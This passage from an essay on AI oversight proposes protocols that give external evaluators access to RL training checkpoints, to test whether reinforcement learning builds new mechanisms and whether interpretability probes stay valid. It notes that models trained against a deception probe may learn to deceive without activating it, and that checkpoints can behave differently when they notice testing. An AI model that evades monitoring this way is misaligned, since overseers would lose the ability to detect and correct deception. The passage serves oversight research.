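Only the aggregate results leave the company. Storage is a minor cost, since ten copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 take up about 21 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers also already have some of the tools. Anthropic looked for declining abilities in Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing scores on about 200 tasks across successive checkpoints, and found declines on eight of them.

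The evaluator's sample can be fairly small. Six types of task on ten checkpoints give 60 sets of results. If 12 sets are wrong, rerunning 12 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong set. The chance is 75% if six are wrong, but only 20% if one is. The evaluator should therefore also always rerun checkpoint 3 and the final checkpoint, because an error in either could change the main conclusion.

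### What could go wrong

A company could run the protocol on several models, or with several dictionaries, and publish only the most reassuring result. To prevent this, it should name the model and register the analysis before RL begins, then publish the results whatever they are.

A hash proves that a checkpoint file has not changed since the company saved it, but not that the company labelled it correctly. A checkpoint labelled "before RL" could already have been trained with some RL.

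The evaluator can test the labels by replaying part of the run. This requires two checkpoints saved close together, the stored rollouts and the optimiser's internal state. Repeating the updates from the first checkpoint should reproduce the weights of the second, apart from small numerical differences. For checkpoint 3, the evaluator should replay the last SFT or preference-tuning updates before it and the first RL updates after it.

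If a company rewards a model for keeping a deception feature inactive, the model may learn to deceive without activating it. Anthropic monitored features during Mythos Preview's RL and sometimes fixed problems it found this way, but never used feature activations as a direct training signal. In every disclosure, the company should state whether and how it used such measurements in training, because a probe used in training is no longer an independent test.

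**Base models that learned from RL-trained models.** Solutions written by RL-trained models can enter pretraining data as well as midtraining data, so even checkpoint 1 may have learned from them. Anthropic lists internet text up to May 2025 and internally generated data among the training data for Claude Opus 4.6.

This could hide a gradual build-up of new mechanisms. Suppose that in each generation, 10% of the gain from RL comes from mechanisms that RL built, and the next generation learns those mechanisms in pretraining from the older model's text. Every study would report 90% reuse, but over several generations the models would accumulate mechanisms that did not come from human text.

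Researchers who want to know whether RL creates new mechanisms at all need to search the pretraining data for model-written reasoning, or repeat the experiment on a base model trained only on older text. They can ignore where the base model's mechanisms came from if they only want to know whether a probe built on that model will still work after RL.

### Where outside access stands

Outside evaluators have tested unreleased checkpoints, but mainly for behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic reports that the institute looked for sabotage of safety research and found none. The released version refused fewer legitimate requests than this checkpoint and remarked more often on being tested, so even behavioural results from one checkpoint may not hold exactly for the next.

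Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that month, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, that OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could in principle work with checkpoints, but a commitment to host them does not guarantee checkpoint access.

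The White House accord of September 2026 is less likely to help, because an auditor can check a company's controls without examining its models. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press described a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording might be broad enough to cover checkpoints, but it does not mention them. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research and development before release, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover intermediate checkpoints.

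None of these arrangements, as announced or written, clearly guarantees access to a checkpoint series. The embedded evaluators have the best chance of getting it, because they would work where the checkpoints are. Their agreements would need to require the company to save the checkpoints and give the evaluators the right to run a fixed protocol on them.
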